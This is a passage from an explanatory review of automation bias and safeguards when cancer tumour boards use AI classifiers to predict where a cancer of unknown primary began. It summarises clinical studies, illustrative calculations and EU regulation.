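Some invented response rates show how much certainty a board would need in a case like this.

| Treatment | Chance of response if the cancer began in the kidney | Chance of response if it began elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney cancer drugs | 40% | 5% |
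| Empirical chemotherapy | 5% | 30% |

If the board thinks there is a 50% chance of kidney cancer, the kidney drugs have a 22.5% chance of working and chemotherapy has a 17.5% chance. The two treatments are equally likely to work when the chance of kidney cancer is about 42%. So the board could reasonably choose the kidney drugs even if it thought the prediction was slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

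Suppose a site's own regimen is only a little better than empirical chemotherapy. It works in 35% of patients if the predicted site is right and 20% if it is wrong, while chemotherapy works in 30% either way. The board would need to be at least 67% sure of the site before switching. The board estimates these percentages after weighing all the evidence, and it can't simply substitute a classifier's score.

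The trials are another reason for caution, because a CUP that resembles a kidney cancer may not respond like one. If the kidney drugs worked in only 25% of such patients instead of 40%, the board would need to be about 56% sure of a kidney origin instead of 42%. When the estimate is close to the threshold, a stain or a second look at the scans will probably help more than further argument about the score. In one British hospital, radiologists re-examined the scans of patients with provisional CUP in the liver and found that 34% met the criteria for bile duct cancer.

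## Do doctors and teams defer too much to the model?

No published experiment seems to have given a tumour board wrong predictions of a cancer's origin to see how often it accepts them. The Duke exercise came closest, since it recorded how oncologists changed their plans after seeing a prediction. But the oncologists worked alone, and nobody knew which predictions were wrong. Other studies of AI at tumour boards compare the model's decisions with the board's. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence for Decision Making in Thoracic Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards* reports that the AI's recommendation matched the board's in 39 of 52 cases. Because the AI and the board decided separately, their agreement doesn't show what the board would have decided after seeing the AI's answer.

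The evidence comes from related tasks in which researchers know the right answer, so they can see how people respond when the machine is wrong. People quite often follow it. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it takes two forms. A doctor makes an error of commission by accepting a wrong output despite evidence against it, and an error of omission by missing something because the machine didn't flag it. A board could make both errors if it accepted a wrong prediction of pancreatic cancer and stopped looking for a breast tumour.

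### Pathologists estimating tumour content

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells, a judgement that also helps to decide whether a CUP sample is good enough for an origin classifier. Each participant assessed 20 images without AI help and, two weeks later, the same images with an AI model's estimate on the screen. For half the images in each round, they had only ten seconds. The AI estimates were the real output of a working model, which was accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

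The experts' average error fell with the model's help, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum tumour content for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been on the correct side when working alone ended up on the wrong side, as did the AI. Only 29 estimates went from wrong to right with the AI, even though the experts' average error improved.

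The 7% understates the chance that an expert will follow bad advice, because it is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for a quarter of the estimates, and that the experts alone had been right in 80% of those. The AI could then have misled experts in 112 estimates, and the 38 where it did would be 34% of them.

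However, the AI may not have caused all 38 switches. Tumour content is hard to judge by eye, and no group assessed the images twice without AI to show how often people change their assessments anyway.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate toward a number one has seen. In their statistical model, experts gave their own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44 when making a final estimate. Ignoring the model's constant term, an expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would move to about 29%, crossing the 25% line. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the time limit and 0.48 with it.

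Calling this a bias is debatable. If an adviser is independent and about as good as you are, it is sensible to average your estimate with theirs, and people generally move only about 30% of the way towards advice. But it is worrying that the experts moved towards the AI whether or not this improved their estimates.

Harmful switches were equally common with and without time pressure (19 of 280 estimates in each condition). The estimates after these switches were further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 points against 19.4), but the difference could be due to chance because there were few cases and the errors varied widely. A ten-second countdown also differs from the pressure on a tumour board, which comes from the length of the case list.

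### What wrong advice does to accuracy

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

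*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some with false alarms from an AI tool that looks for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). The table gives the results of both experiments by the readers' experience.

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, with right advice and with wrong advice | Scans rated normal, without AI and with an AI false alarm |
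|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% and 19.8% | 63.3% and 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% and 24.8% | 60.0% and 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% and 45.5% | 63.3% and 63.3% |

The mammography figures compare how radiologists did with wrong advice and with right advice, so the large fall includes any help that the right advice gave. They don't show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done alone. The aneurysm study compares readers with their own unaided ratings, and the inexperienced readers got worse. But each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so it may be partly luck that the very experienced readers were never swayed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, cites a larger simulation with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below its unaided level.

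The advice in the mammography experiment was also wrong unusually often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, cautions against applying the experiment's figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. Mammogram readers might follow a better tool even more readily, though it would give them wrong advice less often.

People seem to defer to AI partly because they look less carefully. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked radiologists' eyes. When the AI missed a cancer, the radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

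Written cases are closer to what a tumour board discusses. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. One group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted the recommendations.

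Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's favoured diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. If these scores cover all six cases, the drop in score on the three with faulty advice was probably about twice the average. As with the mammograms, though, the comparison group had good advice, so the trial can't separate the harm of being misled from the loss of useful help.

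Doctors may follow a model's advice even when they rate it poorly. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors tended to rate a language model's misleading answers neutrally or negatively, yet their diagnoses usually failed to improve after they saw those answers and sometimes got worse. Seeing the model's reasoning didn't help. The study's estimate is so imprecise that the size of the effect is almost unknown, but rare diseases are like CUP in that few doctors have seen enough cases to be confident without help.

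### Refusing good advice

People can also reject output that would have helped them, which *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a paper by radiology societies, calls algorithmic aversion. This also happened to some extent in the tumour-content experiment. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) concluded in their first account of it, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, that the experts were largely unwilling to adopt advice that contradicted their first judgement, whether the advice was right or wrong.

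This is compatible with the finding that the AI's estimate carried nearly half the weight, because an expert's estimate can change without changing the decision. An expert who estimates 10% and moves halfway towards an AI estimate of 30% ends at 20%, still below the 25% threshold. A board can't average a bowel cancer with a kidney cancer, but a prediction could similarly make its members less sure of their diagnosis without making them order another test.

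Experienced people rely on AI least. Rosbach and colleagues sorted their participants into four bands of experience, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each higher band, on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants with more than 15 years' experience therefore relied on the AI about 0.18 less than those with under five, although only two participants were in the least experienced band. People who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less. Experience helps people resist bad advice, but it can also lead them to reject good advice.

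Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Access to the model brought no significant improvement, even though the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have rejected a good answer from the model, while others may never have received one because they asked it poor questions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which the same model brought a modest improvement.

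Dismissing a model's predictions could leave wrong diagnoses in place. If pathologists had dismissed every disagreement with the Heidelberg classifier for brain tumours, they would have kept 129 diagnoses that the team changed after further testing.

In CUP, it's much harder to tell whether a board was right to reject a model's prediction. Nobody knows, for example, how many of the predictions that the French national board did not follow were correct. A board has a good reason to reject advice when it has information that the model lacks. At the thoracic board, the AI's recommendation matched the board's in 30 of the 33 cases that included the cancer's stage, but in only 9 of the 19 that left it out.

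Doctors need a reason to doubt a particular prediction, because general suspicion is a poor remedy for over-reliance on the model. If 75 of 100 predictions are right and a doctor rejects half of them at random, the doctor will reject about 37 right answers along with about 13 wrong ones.

### Do doctors lose the skill to disagree?

Doctors can catch a model's mistakes only if they can do the job without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors lost skill at four Polish centres that introduced AI for finding polyps at the end of 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

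The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days when they worked without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

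This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived. Busier endoscopists might find fewer adenomas even if they had never used AI.

Newer evidence from Norway is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

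| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp after its removal were 0.93 times the original odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This figure isn't adjusted for differences between patients. It is consistent with a modest loss of skill, but a fall as large as the Polish one (0.69 after adjustment) looks unlikely. The studies used different tools and measured different outcomes. The Polish endoscopists were also still using AI on other days. Perhaps people search less carefully while they are used to having help, and recover once it is removed.

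The experienced Norwegian endoscopists didn't improve with the AI switched on. They may have ignored its prompts or already been finding nearly everything it flagged.

No comparable study exists for CUP. A pathologist who usually saw the model's prediction first might get out of practice at choosing stains to find where a cancer began. But pathologists use the same stains every week on tumours whose origin is easier to establish, which should maintain that skill. If they lose any skill, it will probably be the less often used one of deciding what to do when the stains are inconclusive.

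### What a group adds

The members of a tumour board know different things about the patient, which should protect them from being misled by a wrong prediction. How much it protects them depends on whether they judge independently and speak up.

Suppose that a prediction is wrong and that each of five members has a 30% chance of noticing something that doesn't fit. If they judge independently, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them notices. If each would voice the doubt only half the time, the chance that the board hears one falls to 56%. And if four of them assume that the pathologist has already checked the score, it falls to 15%. (The percentages are invented, but the board has the same five people in all three cases.)

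The way boards prepare can make their members' opinions less independent. *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards* describes a Turkish board whose members receive each patient's information from the treating doctor a week before the meeting. This gives them time to think, which a board probably needs to work well. But if the file includes an origin prediction, every member may see it before looking at the scans or slides. The prediction could then anchor everyone's judgement, so even if they agreed, they would not have reached that view independently.

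Research on automation bias began in aviation, and one experiment from that field gives some reason to doubt that adding people reduces errors. In a simulated flight task that Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt reported in 2000, two-person crews were about as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to flag, and to follow its wrong directions. But both crew members were watching much the same instruments. A radiologist and a pathologist look at different evidence, so a tumour board has a better chance of catching an error, as long as its members share what they know.

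Groups are often bad at pooling what their members know separately. They tend to discuss what everybody already knows, because any member can bring it up, while a fact that only one person knows comes up only if that person mentions it. Psychologists call a case a hidden profile when the right answer becomes clear only after people share the facts that each of them holds alone.

A wrong origin prediction could easily discourage members of a tumour board from sharing their separate doubts. Suppose a classifier scores a tumour's origin as 0.93 for the bowel and 0.07 for the lung. The radiologist has noticed a faint shadow in the lung, the oncologist knows that the patient smoked heavily, and the pathologist thinks the glands look slightly wrong for bowel cancer. Each may decide that their own doubt is too small to raise against such a high score.

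Each of the three facts would change little on its own. If each makes a lung origin three times as likely relative to a bowel origin, any one of them lowers the probability of bowel cancer only from 93% to 82%. All three together lower it to 33%, if they are independent. The board would therefore reach the right answer only if three people each mentioned a fact that seemed unimportant.

Seniority could help or hurt. The very experienced readers in the mammography and aneurysm experiments resisted wrong advice best, so a senior pathologist who distrusts a prediction may save the board from a mistake. But if the senior person endorses the prediction first, a junior colleague who disagrees has to contradict both the model and a more senior colleague. Experience in one field also may not carry over to another. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and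 junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. An oncologist with 30 years' experience of chemotherapy may still be close to a novice at interpreting an origin classifier's score.

Long case lists leave tumour board members less time to raise tentative doubts. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence on Tumor Boards* describes increasing strain on cancer teams from rising patient numbers and tight budgets. When a prediction includes a named site of origin and a score, accepting it is the quickest way to get to the next patient. Nobody has measured how often boards accept predictions for this reason.

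It's also unclear how often boards are wrong in general. Ivashchuk and Hovornyan (2026) put the share of mistaken final decisions at 4 to 47% in *Prospective multi-centre evaluation of guideline−based artificial intelligence to streamline multidisciplinary tumour board*. That range is too wide to be much use for judging any particular board, and it may cover studies that defined mistakes very differently.

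Teams can reject predictions, as the Melbourne researchers and the French board did. Both were expert panels that had set out to weigh the evidence, so they show what a team can do with good procedures and enough time. A local board that sees a few CUP patients a year may behave differently. Frequent disagreement, like that between the Duke oncologists, is useful to a board only if each doctor gives a view before hearing the other's.

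### How a wrong prediction could harm a patient with CUP

Researchers have documented that classifiers sometimes give confident wrong answers, as GDD-ENS did for 36% of the rare tumours whose types weren't on its list, and that doctors sometimes change treatment after a prediction. But no published case seems to follow a patient with CUP from a wrong prediction to a worse outcome. The other steps by which a wrong prediction could lead to harm are plausible, though some have better support than others.

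**A predicted site can end the search for the primary early** by making further tests seem unnecessary. If a model predicts bile duct cancer and the scan shows a mass in the liver, the team may skip a mammogram or a stain for kidney cancer. The eye-tracking study supports this indirectly, because radiologists searched less when the AI had found nothing. The harm is greatest when the true cancer is one that doctors can treat well. If doctors treat a patient's breast cancer as pancreatic cancer, the patient may miss hormone treatment that could have worked for years. A mix-up between two cancers treated with the same chemotherapy may do no harm.

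Stopping the search early can also be right. Onkopedia advises against repeated searches because they rarely find the primary, and some patients don't have the time or strength for more tests. Teams make a mistake when they let the prediction replace a basic test that the patient would otherwise have had.

**The team may choose tests that are likely to fit the prediction even if it is wrong.** After a prediction of pancreatic cancer, a pathologist might stain for CK7. A positive result would fit the prediction, but many lung cancers also make CK7. If CK7 is equally common in both cancers, the stain can't help distinguish them, although a positive result may make everyone more confident. TTF-1 would be a better choice because about 80% of lung adenocarcinomas make it. Assuming pancreatic cancers almost never do, a positive result would point strongly to the lung, and a negative one would make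 lung cancer about five times less likely relative to pancreatic cancer. If only one section of tissue is left, using it for CK7 could remove the board's last chance to find a mistake in the prediction.

No one has counted how often doctors and teams defer too much to the model in CUP. But in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of radiology residents, some participants kept their reading but became more confident in it after seeing the AI's output. The main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

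**A tentative label can become firm as it is copied between documents.** A laboratory might report that a tumour's profile favours the pancreas or bile ducts, with a score of 0.72. The oncologist's letter then calls it a probable pancreatic cancer, and the referral to another hospital lists "metastatic pancreatic cancer" as a diagnosis, omitting the score, the bile ducts and the word "probable". A doctor at the second hospital may then treat the letter and the laboratory report as independent evidence, although the letter's diagnosis came from the report.

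Funding rules add to the pressure, because an Australian doctor who must name where a cancer began to get a subsidised drug has little reason to stress how uncertain that site is. But nobody has traced how predictions of origin change as they pass through patients' records.

**The model's answers can come back as training data.** GPSai's developers trained it on the diagnoses that hospitals submitted. Suppose a hospital accepts a GPSai prediction of lung cancer, and a year later sends a new biopsy from the same patient with "lung cancer" on the form. If GPSai predicts lung cancer again, the prediction will look correct. If the sample is then added to the next training set, the model will learn from its own earlier answer. If the patient actually had pancreatic cancer, both the prediction and the training label would be wrong.

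For now the effect is probably small. The 704 diagnoses that Caris changed in eight months equal only about 0.3% of the number of tumours in the training set. The risk is higher for rare cancers, where a few dozen wrong labels could be a large share of the examples. There is no public information on whether such cases have been used to train any later version of the model.

### Why the mistakes stay hidden

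In the experiments, the researchers knew the right answer, so they could count every error. Doctors who treat CUP rarely learn where the cancer began. If a board accepts 100 predictions and 25 are wrong, and the primary later emerges in 10% of the patients, the doctors will discover only two or three of the mistakes. They may discover even fewer, because doctors who believe they know the primary have less reason to look for another one.

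The patient's response to treatment gives only a weak clue to whether the board chose the right site. Suppose a board is 70% sure of a site, and the drugs for that site work in 35% of patients if the board is right and in 20% if it is wrong. If the treatment fails, the probability that the site was right falls only from 70% to 65%. If it works, the probability rises to 80%. Most patients with CUP do badly whatever the cause, so it is hard to tell from a death whether the treatment was wrong.

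This makes it very hard for doctors to learn how far to trust a classifier. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check, and a cancer's origin is among the hardest outputs to check when nobody can find the primary tumour. An oncologist who accepts ten predictions a year, a quarter of them wrong, would see a mistake exposed about once every four years. Dratsch and colleagues built their radiologists' trust with ten correct suggestions in a row. In CUP, a few years of predictions that nobody contradicts could have the same effect, even if some of them are wrong.

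## What guards against over-reliance, in the clinic and in law?

Mistakes in cancer of unknown primary (CUP) come to light so rarely that a board can't learn from experience alone when to doubt a classifier. Safeguards therefore have to work while the board is deciding. The simplest is to require independent confirming evidence before changing a diagnosis. Researchers have tested several others on doctors, with mixed results, but apparently never on a tumour board weighing an origin prediction.

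### Do explanations protect doctors from a bad model?

If a model shows why it reached an answer, a doctor who sees that the reason is irrelevant ought to reject the answer. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised trial published in 2023. The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part online between April 2022 and January 2023.

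Each participant saw nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was present. Two cases had no AI predictions, to measure how well the participants did alone. Six included a model's predictions, and one included advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomised 226 participants to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see only the predictions.

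The explanations were heatmaps laid over the X-ray, showing which areas had most influenced the model. Some of the models were deliberately bad. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that rated patients aged 80 or older as highly likely to have pneumonia. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

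Participants working alone were right in 73% of their assessments. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with heatmap explanations. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps therefore recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, and that difference could be due to chance. Most of the loss without explanations came from participants diagnosing diseases that the patients didn't have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had made the faulty explanations obvious and expected people to notice.

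The trial was limited because no real patient was at risk and the participants were younger than average. They were also the clinicians who choose treatment, and other specialists might have understood the heatmaps better. A molecular pathologist reading a list of mutations is more likely to spot a bad reason for a prediction than a hospital doctor looking at coloured patches on an X-ray. But an oncologist who receives the same list may be more like the trial's participants.

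Later studies mostly found the same. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. There was no real change in the share of wrong advice they overrode, which was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them. The explanations made people more willing to agree but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans first without AI, then with AI, then with AI and a heatmap. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%, so nearly all of the gain came from the AI's prediction.

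Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found exceptions. In 11 of its 57 studies, clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, partly because of good explanations. But three of those 11 also found over-reliance or a related bias, particularly when the explanation was very reassuring or time was short.

Supporting evidence can mislead as well. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

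In 48 of the decisions, the doctor's initial answer was right and the model's was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the model, and in 23 of the 25 where they saw no support. The numbers are small, and the doctors rated the sources themselves, so some may have thought a source supported the model because its answer had already persuaded them. Still, a positive CK7 stain could influence a tumour board in much the same way after a prediction of pancreatic cancer, because it seems to support the prediction but also fits several other cancers.

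### Letting the model withhold an answer

Most classifiers already give no prediction when no cancer type scores highly enough, in the hope that doctors will then decide as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They gave 259 clinicians nine cases of respiratory failure each, the first three without AI and the other six with AI predictions. One group saw every prediction. The other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of predictions likely to do harm.

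The table covers only the conditions for which the model had a potentially harmful prediction.

| What clinicians saw | Right treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The wrong prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the model had withheld it | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its usual level. But the clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they had without AI, perhaps because they took a missing prediction to mean that the disease was absent. They had all ticked a box beforehand to confirm that it didn't mean that. A small-print warning on an origin report probably won't work any better. The effect seemed weaker among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, but Jabbour and colleagues didn't design the trial to compare those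 groups.

A board could make the same mistake. If a classifier gives no prediction, someone may conclude that the tumour can't be a kidney or breast cancer because the model would have identified it, and so nobody orders the kidney stain.

The trial also tested the method under easier conditions than it would face in practice. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so they hid every wrong one, and only about 11% of those they hid were correct. A real classifier has to use its own scores, so it also hides many correct predictions and shows some wrong ones with high scores, as GDD-ENS did.

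### Showing the leading alternatives

A report can also list several possible origins. Ghani and colleagues report that, among metastases, GPSai's top category was wrong in 6.8% of the tumours it called, and neither of its top two was right in 2.6%. Listing the runner-up as well would therefore show the board the right answer in about three fifths of the cases where the top answer is wrong.

A method called conformal prediction could also vary the length of the list with the model's uncertainty. Developers take tumours of known origin that the model hasn't trained on and look at the score each one's true type received. Suppose the true type scored at least 0.15 in 90% of them. For a new patient, the software then lists every type that scores at least 0.15. If a tumour scored 0.55 for bowel, 0.25 for stomach and 0.12 for pancreas, the list would contain bowel and stomach. About 90% of lists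 made this way should include the true type.

In tests on several cancer classification tasks, *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) found that the list of possible labels contained the correct one for 79.7% of the samples whose top answer was wrong. In one example, the model's top answer for a triple-negative breast cancer was a subtype treated with different drugs, but the list also included triple-negative.

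The 90% is an average over all patients, so the lists could be nearly always right for bowel cancer and often wrong for bile duct cancer. It also holds only if new patients resemble those used to set the threshold, which nobody can check in CUP. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared such lists with the labels that several experts had given the same samples. The lists reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones. On a tumour board, each unlikely addition could lead to another stain, using tissue that the sample can't spare.

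According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), it is not yet clear how such lists affect human decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty. Giving a single answer with a percentage is not obviously safer. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* describes a study in which showing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but made it worse when the AI was highly certain. In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, the AI gave one wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence.

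### Writing down the team's own view first

A board could rank the likely origins before seeing the AI's prediction. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends an independent first read of this kind. The idea is that members who have already committed to a view will compare it with the model's answer instead of starting from that answer.

The best trial of whether doctors should consult AI before or after answering found little difference in overall scores. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomised 70 US doctors to consult a customised language model either at the start of a written case or after answering alone. Those who saw the AI first averaged 85% and those who answered first averaged 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage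 points higher.

We can learn little from that trial about how doctors respond to wrong advice. The model alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, so deferring to it was mostly a good policy. A trial for CUP would need a classifier that is wrong more often, and cases in which the researchers know where the cancer began.

Forming an opinion first doesn't fully protect doctors from over-relying on AI. The dermatology doctors all answered before they saw the model's answer, yet they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), specialists who made their own diagnosis first also converged strongly on the AI's.

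In the Everett trial, the doctors who answered first then pasted their answers into the model, and its supposedly independent analysis seemed to follow theirs. Everett and colleagues had told it to analyse the case before considering the doctor's view. A doctor's opinion can't affect a classifier that reads only RNA, but it could affect a language model that summarises the case for a board, so that model should get the case without the board's opinion.

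I would still expect boards to gain from writing their view down, even if it changes few decisions on the day. -

A ranked list with rough percentages gives the board the starting estimate it needs to judge how far a prediction should change its view. The board can also use the list to check later how often the model changed people's minds. If each member writes a list privately before the discussion, the radiologist's doubt about a lung shadow is recorded before a score of 0.93 can discourage anyone from mentioning it.

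Writing down an opinion before seeing the score would take a few minutes per patient, and the laboratory would have to be careful to send the sequencing report without the score. People may also cling to a first opinion they have written down, and so reject good advice.

### Local validation and training

A classifier's published accuracy was measured on other hospitals' patients. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, recommends asking whether the developers studied similar patients to their own, what happens when the model is wrong and who is accountable when it fails. A hospital can also test the classifier on tumours of known origin from its own patients, ideally metastases, because primary tumours are easier to classify.

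A small local test can't measure accuracy precisely. If the classifier is right in 46 of 50 metastases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%. Those 50 might include two bile duct cancers, which is far too few to judge it on the cancers that boards find hardest. A local test is better at catching gross failures, such as a scanner or sequencing method that the model can't handle. Hospitals should repeat it when the laboratory changes its method. Similarly, when Caris moved to a new sequencing platform, it validated GPSai only on cases from that platform.

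Training users has a weaker record. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, an exercise meant to help doctors judge how far to trust an AI's list of diagnoses did not make them more accurate. Doctors who did the exercise overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, warnings did reduce how far people absorbed an AI's bias, but the participants were 175 students, average age 18.5, classifying fictitious tissue samples.

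### Logging disagreements and following patients

A log could show whether the board or the model was right when they disagreed. But a log can easily omit useful information. Caris, for example, can't say why about a quarter of the cases it flagged kept their old diagnosis, which it could have learned by recording one more line per case.

Boards should also log the cases where everyone agreed, because a list of disagreements would miss any shared mistakes. Somebody then has to check later scans, biopsies and any post-mortem for a primary tumour. If a board logs 20 predictions a year and a primary emerges in 10% of patients, it will be able to check two of those predictions. At the same rate, a national log of 400 predictions would include 40 that could be checked. If 30 of those were right, the model's estimated accuracy would be 75%, give or take about 13 percentage points.

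It would help if someone other than the treating doctors kept a tally of how often the AI's predictions proved right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that doctors struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, so their memory of past cases is a poor substitute.

### A one-page board record

A single page could hold most of these safeguards. The patient below is invented.

| Entry | Example |
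|---|---|
| Prior view, written before anyone saw the score | Pancreas or bile ducts 50%, lung 25%, stomach 15%, other 10%. The radiologist put lung first. |
| Prediction | Non-small cell lung cancer 0.86, pancreas and bile ducts 0.09. Gene-activity model, with its version and date. Sample 35% tumour. |
| Confirming evidence that the model did not use | Tobacco damage in the DNA. A 9 mm lung nodule that the radiologist described before the prediction. |
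| Evidence that overlaps with the model's inputs | Positive TTF-1 stain. |
| Conflicting evidence | No enlarged lymph nodes in the chest. A KRAS mutation, which most pancreatic cancers have. |
| Decision | Treat as lung cancer. The board is about 75% sure. The pathologist wanted one more stain. |
| What would reopen the case | A mass in the pancreas on a later scan, a second biopsy with different stains, or doubt about the sample's identity. |
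| Follow-up | A named person checks for a primary at three months, at a year and after death. |

The separate row for overlapping evidence makes it harder to count the TTF-1 stain twice. If the oncologist copies the decision row word for word into the letter, doctors at the next hospital will see "about 75% sure" instead of a bare diagnosis of lung cancer. The page would take perhaps five minutes to fill in. No trial seems to have tested a page like this in CUP.

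### European law

In the EU, a company that sells an origin classifier must comply with two laws. The first, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/746, covers software as well as chemical tests and has applied since May 2022. It puts tests for diagnosing cancer in class C, the second highest of its four risk classes. A notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products, must therefore approve the test before it goes on sale. Tests already sold under the older rules can stay on the market until the end of 2028 if their makers met certain deadlines.

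Alternatively, under Article 5(5), a hospital can make a test and use it on its own patients without involving a notified body, as long as it has a suitable quality system and doesn't pass the test to another organisation. From the end of 2030, the hospital must also justify why no equivalent test on the market would do.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds duties for high-risk systems. A diagnostic test counts as high-risk if it uses AI and must be assessed by a notified body, so a commercial origin classifier qualifies. A hospital's own classifier doesn't seem to count as high-risk, because no notified body has to assess it.

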